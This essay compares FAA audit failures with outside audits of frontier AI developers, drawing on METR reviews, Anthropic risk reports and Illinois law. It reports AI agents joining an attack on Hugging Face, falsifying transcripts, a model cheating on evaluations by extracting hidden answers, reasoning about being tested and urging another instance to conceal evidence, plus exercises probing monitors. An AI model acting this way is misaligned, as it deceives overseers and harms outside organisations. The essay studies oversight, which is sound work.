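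The California Legislature noted that the frontier of AI is "rapidly evolving", and a threshold written into a statute could be out of date before it took effect. This is a good argument against putting a number in the law, but a much weaker one against letting an agency set the number and revise it. The abandoned commission in SB 813 might have grown into roughly that kind of agency.

Illinois and the EU also differ on who pays the auditor. In Illinois the developer hires its own, much as Southwest hired the designees who approved its used aircraft. The ban on payment by result prevents the crudest form of pressure, but a developer can still choose a more lenient auditor the following year, because the Act sets no minimum term for the appointment and does not require the developer to explain a change. An evaluator appointed by the European Commission does not need to please the developer.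 However, the Commission must decide to start an evaluation, while the Illinois audit happens every year whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

### Voluntary checks

Developers can also invite outsiders to investigate. The most prominent recent case followed a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the attack using a model from the same family as the one that took part in it. The investigation used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator McNerney's website.

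Illinois would probably permit this arrangement, since nothing suggests that the credits depended on METR's findings. Still, a serious investigation can cost more than a small non-profit can easily pay, which gives the developer influence over how much outsiders can examine. Using a related model to analyse the evidence is also risky, because it might share a weakness with the model under investigation and overlook the same things.

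In September 2026 the heads of two developers promised more permanent access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to accept embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators who work inside a company could see decisions as staff make them, instead of reconstructing them from records a year later. But by working alongside the staff, they may come to share their assumptions. The company could also end the arrangement unless a contract prevented it.

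On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but it extends the idea of an outside auditor to companies that had not made Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", which may be meant to provide that oversight.

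### Proposals for levels of assurance

The word "audit" can describe a week of reading documents or a year of work inside a company. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed a scale to distinguish them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels, rising from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification designed to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

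They want auditors to verify a company's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. That evaluation goes beyond what Illinois requires. An auditor who did both could tell the invented developer that it had followed its biological weapons threshold but that the threshold was too high.

A scale of this kind would help readers of the Illinois reports. Two auditors could both certify that a developer had substantially complied, one after reading minutes and the other after rerunning some of the tests, and the Act gives them no standard terms for the difference. Because the Act requires auditors to describe their methods, a careful reader could work out the difference if the redactions left enough detail.

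The higher levels would be expensive and intrusive, and a developer would have to trust the auditor with material that competitors and foreign governments would like to steal. They also need standards, which are still scarce. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but those come largely from financial auditing and offer little help in deciding whether a test for biological weapons knowledge was hard enough. AB 1405 appears to allow for this problem, since it requires auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

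## Applying the FAA audit findings to AI developers

From 2028, Illinois will require AI developers to hire auditors, who will have few standards to work from. They could draw some of their questions from the Inspector General's airline reports, because five weaknesses that the Inspector General found at FAA offices have close counterparts at companies that train frontier models. The evidence about those companies is thinner. Most of it comes from METR, the non-profit that investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and mainly concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, which voluntarily gave METR access. Companies that have admitted fewer outsiders may be doing better or worse.

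### Testing whether a safeguard works

An FAA inspector could truthfully record that American Airlines had a procedure for identifying hazards while the airline flew unairworthy aircraft without a risk assessment. Similarly, an AI developer may truthfully tell an auditor that it screens requests for help with weapons, but that answer shows little about how well the screening works. The auditor would learn more by picking a failure the company already knows about and asking which safeguard should have caught it. The evidence would be dated records of when the fault began, when somebody noticed it, and whether the company then looked for the same fault elsewhere.

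In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a gap in a classifier, software that screens for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the full report, the company then judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be higher than it had previously assessed. During that time, Anthropic could have told any auditor that it had a classifier, but an auditor who sent test requests through every route that customers use would have had a better chance of finding the gap.

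Large counts can be as uninformative as a "yes" answer. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and that a monitoring system checked each action before the agent could carry it out. The monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about 21,000 in the month. These figures do not show how many harmful actions got through. Few blocks could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is lax, just as few hazard reports at an airline could mean that the airline is safe or that employees are not reporting hazards.

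An auditor can test a monitor by planting harmful actions and counting how many it misses. METR staff have done similar work. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists a three-week exercise against part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March and another against OpenAI's in October, the second with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both uncovered vulnerabilities that METR described as novel.

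### Checking the company's own ratings

At Southwest, the FAA relied on the airline's judgment that baggage errors below 1,500 pounds were harmless. An auditor of an AI developer should check whether someone with no stake in the result would reach the company's rating from the same records. This requires the raw results and a second person to rate them without seeing the company's rating.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows why the raw results matter. The company rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development (R&D) as very low. Most of its tests of autonomous work were no longer useful because the model scored close to the maximum, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest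 improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. The survey would therefore have given the same result whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 1 percent or 45 percent.

Employees could also tell from the survey's title and wording that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level. Five of the 16 initially gave an answer that implied more risk than "unlikely", and Anthropic followed up only with those five. METR saw no reason to think staff had pressed them hard, but it thought people might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either adding an option below 1 percent or letting respondents choose any percentage.

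METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The rating was probably right, but Anthropic had not shown that it was. An FAA inspector could reasonably have concluded the same about one of American's "low" ratings.

Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The figure rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. The company used its own models for the ratings and, as Business Today reports, acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. It is hard to guess whether any error would make the figure too high or too low, since a high figure may impress investors and a low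 one may reassure regulators. An auditor could have outside researchers re-rate a random sample of tasks and publish how often they agreed with the model.

### Thresholds and scoring rules

A rating can also depend on a rule that looks like a technicality. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often in these tests than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. For instance, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

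| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

The interval in the middle row extends past five working years because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

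If METR had published only the 11-hour figure, it would have followed its normal method and left readers unaware of how little the number meant. An auditor should ask the developer for the result under each reasonable rule, and for dated evidence that it chose its rule before seeing the scores.

The same problem arises when an estimate falls close to a threshold. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and it plans to have much stronger security and monitoring by then. In August it reported that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez's edited podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR got 1.97 when it ran the company's private numbers (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

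Anthropic's statement is consistent with 1.97, but the measurement is much too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's published estimate was that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The philosopher Toby Ord gets about 1.4 by treating part of the rise as the one-off effect of a larger training run. Rodriguez reports that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted.

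METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When an estimate could fall on either side of a threshold, the outcome depends on whether the company acts once it can no longer rule out a crossing or waits until its best estimate passes the threshold. An auditor should ask the company to state that choice in writing before the measurement. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed its threshold and is evaluating the implications. According to Rodriguez, it based this on its current pace and on what it expects from its next models.

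### Looking behind a misconfigured test

In 2026 several developers blamed misconfigured test environments for real intrusions by their agents. The explanation may well be accurate each time, but it resembles American's "complacency of the Supervisor" because it stops at the first correctable mistake. A faulty environment explains how an agent could reach another organisation's systems, but not why the agent went ahead or whether the next model would do the same under a different fault.

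The auditor should therefore ask whether the company's correction would have prevented the intrusion if the environment had had a different flaw. Helpful evidence would include the model's training history, records of earlier incidents, and results from testing the corrected model in several environments, each with a different opportunity to break out.

METR published a list of such questions in July. According to The Decoder, they include whether the developer can trace the misbehaviour to particular runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and whether the planned countermeasures would reliably deal with the cause. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

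The Hugging Face investigation answered only some of these questions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and had started looking for ways to cheat. The impossible tasks are a good candidate for a root cause, like the unclear manual behind the tyre pressure records at American, because a company can check all its tests for them. But agents also joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assignment, and fixing the tasks would not change that.

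The three investigators' work did not cover OpenAI's earlier incidents during training, its own investigation or its planned corrections. An auditor checking root causes would probably spend most of the time on those subjects. The investigators had an advantage over an FAA inspector because they could read the agents' recorded reasoning, whereas American's mechanic could not explain why he had signed for steps that did not apply. That evidence still needs checking, because agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

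### Reading the records instead of the summary

The designees who approved Southwest's used aircraft relied on the airline's summaries, which missed hundreds of major repairs. An auditor of an AI developer should state which records its reviewers read themselves, who chose those records, and which conclusions depend on the company's description of something the reviewers did not see.

Anthropic's February survey shows how a summary can be inaccurate without anyone lying. The company reported that none of the participants believed the model had reached the threshold. When METR asked about the follow-up conversations with five employees, Anthropic said that one of them had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. In fact, 15 people thought the chance was below 50 percent and one had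 not directly answered. METR discovered this only because it could question the company, and even then it received summaries of the conversations.

How much METR has been able to see varies a great deal.

| METR's work in 2026 | What it could see | Control the company kept | What the work added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February report on automated research | Survey questions, internal documents, written answers | Veto over publication | Found the miscounted answer and the weak survey |
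| GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, a version without its usual restrictions, its raw reasoning | Approval of the published post | Showed how much cheating affected the score |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | Redaction of non-public information | Reconstructed how the agents cooperated and why they joined |
| Anthropic's August report on misalignment | The company's internal report only | Veto and redaction | A second opinion on the company's reasoning |
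| Pace of research at Anthropic | Scores of unreleased models, staff interviews and other internal data over 11 weeks | Redaction of non-public information | An outside estimate, close to the company's own threshold |

The review of misalignment, meaning models acting against their developer's intentions, most resembles a designee's same-day approval. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and stated its limits at the top. The Southwest designees did not do this for their certificates. Anthropic did not use its veto or its right to redact.

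Deeper access can also leave the public relying on evidence it cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can check the benchmark scores but have to trust METR for much of the rest, including its estimate that AI accounts for most of the acceleration. This is still better than trusting the company, because METR read the records and listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

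Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the causes from the public, but a much weaker one for withholding them from a government agency that can keep secrets. An official who receives only a redacted copy can check little more than a newspaper reader can. Outside reviewers do add some security risk, however. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

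### Counting what the reviewers did not see

Two FAA inspectors covered United's engine operation, and inspectors at the same office marked many questions "not observable". An auditor of an AI developer should establish how much of the relevant activity the reviewers examined and how they chose it. This requires a complete list of the test runs, deployments and incidents in the period, and the auditor rather than the company should draw the sample from it.

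The Hugging Face investigators had three people on site for six days. To read all 1,300 transcripts, each would have had to finish about 70 extremely long transcripts a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, and on the last visit it supplied a fuller set of transcripts because their second report had noted that the data were incomplete. They still warn in their published account that the data omit a small fraction of the activity. The FAA could hide a similar gap by recording a virtual inspection as complete.

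There are also few reviewers. In 2026, METR alone reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports four times, evaluated two models before release, and ran monitoring exercises and investigations. It received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, which should help it hire. But if one organisation does much of the work, its habits and blind spots affect what the public knows about several companies.

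METR also depends on invitations from companies, whereas FAA inspectors do not need to worry about whether an airline will invite them back. To their credit, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this influenced their judgment in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

### An invented audit of a threshold decision

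Suppose a developer's framework requires much stronger security once a model can do the work of a junior researcher. The company tests a new model on 200 research tasks, with a threshold of 50 percent, and surveys 20 employees. A committee decides that the model is below the threshold, and the company starts using it internally. An outside auditor examines the decision a few months later. This example is made up, though several details resemble the cases above.

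| Part of the decision | Document check | Check of samples, ratings and follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | The memo gives 42 percent, below the threshold | The model solved 84 tasks properly and 30 by cheating. The score is 42 percent with cheating as failure, 49 percent with those tasks discarded and 57 percent with cheating as success |
| Labels on the test runs | The memo states that staff reviewed the runs | The auditor reads 40 runs chosen at random and agrees with the company's labels on all of them |
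| Staff survey | All 20 employees answered "unlikely" | Twelve had used the model for more than a week. Asked again, in confidence and for a percentage, nine answer below 10 and three above 40 |
| Approval | The right people signed before the model went into use | Committee members received the 42 percent and never heard about the cheating |
| Follow-up | The framework requires a new test after any major change in tools | Five weeks later, engineers gave the model tools for running its own experiments, and nobody repeated the test |

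The document check takes perhaps a week, and the auditor can honestly report that the company followed its framework. The second check takes longer and requires access to the test runs, the employees and the records of later changes. The auditor then finds one clear breach, the missing retest, which an Illinois auditor would have to describe if it was material. The scoring problem is harder to report because the framework had no rule on cheating. An auditor who compares conduct only with the framework might leave the problem out or put it among the recommendations.

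The second check does not prove the committee wrong. The auditor agrees with the company's labels, and METR itself usually counts cheating as failure. The auditor could accept the conclusion and still find the evidence inadequate, as METR did in its review of the February survey. The result would be a new test with the new tools, scored by a rule the company sets beforehand.

The second auditor had more time as well as a better method, so the example cannot show how much each contributed. The OIG's comparison at American had the same weakness. An auditor with a week could probably still find the most important fact by asking for the list of test runs marked as cheating.

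### Where the comparison fails

Airlines must follow specific technical rules as well as run a safety management system, so American Airlines broke a rule when it flew with an inoperative evacuation slide, however its staff rated the risk. Most AI rules don't include specific technical requirements, so an auditor who thinks a developer's threshold is too high will usually have no violation to report.

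Airlines also have a long accident record. Engineers know roughly how often engines fail and with what consequences, so an inspector can check an airline's risk rating against data. Nobody has comparable figures for the catastrophes that AI frameworks address, so the likelihood half of a risk rating is mostly judgment. Smaller events could supply some of the missing data. Anthropic's systems send about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, and an auditor could track how many turn out to be serious and whether similar ones return, as the FAA could do with repeat violations.

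AI models also change faster than aircraft. An aircraft type flies for decades, while Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. METR began its official review of the February report on 6 March and published it on 8 May, and the review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model. An annual audit could easily describe models that the company has since replaced. In a progress report, METR (2026) argued that periodic assessment of a whole company is more promising for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. Periodic assessment would also cover models used only internally.

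Unlike an aircraft engine, an AI model may be able to recognise that it is being inspected. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and in some of OpenAI's internal incidents the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because a company that can catch this would probably catch worse. If later models showed far fewer problems, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to hide them. An FAA inspector who doubted an airline's spotless record could inspect the aircraft. For AI, METR thinks it is impossible to determine whether problems are absent or hidden without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

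### Show or first step

The FAA's experience partly supports the fear that process audits will produce paperwork for show. At American, inspectors closed cases even though they could not show that the airline's corrections had worked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz comes close to this view about AI, although he was criticising a company's own report, not an outside audit. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he complains that the company several times concedes versions of his objections in its August document but leaves its conclusions unchanged. He also notes that the trust with authority to request an external review of the report had not done so. Another critic, writing about the Hugging Face investigation, accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for the investigation's independence. This critic wanted companies to allow the kind of access the National Transportation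 Safety Board has, by law if necessary after severe incidents.

METR holds that limited reviews are a needed first step. It warned the public not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. But it called the evaluation "an excellent step forward" and favoured trying out such arrangements without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) recommended that the whole industry adopt periodic third-party assessment of the risks from developers' internal use of AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in that project, which gave METR more access and editorial independence than its earlier work had. McCandlish takes a similar position and argues that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture.

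The two views lead to different predictions about what happens after a reviewer objects. If audits are for show, companies will thank the reviewer and change nothing. The record so far is short but somewhat favourable to METR. OpenAI released more transcripts after the investigators noted gaps, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. Anthropic admitted after METR's report that it had crossed its research threshold, though it might have reached that conclusion anyway.

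The terms of access have also improved. Anthropic could veto METR's review of the February report, but for the assessment published in November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. This access still relies on agreements that a company could decline to renew, including after a review it dislikes.
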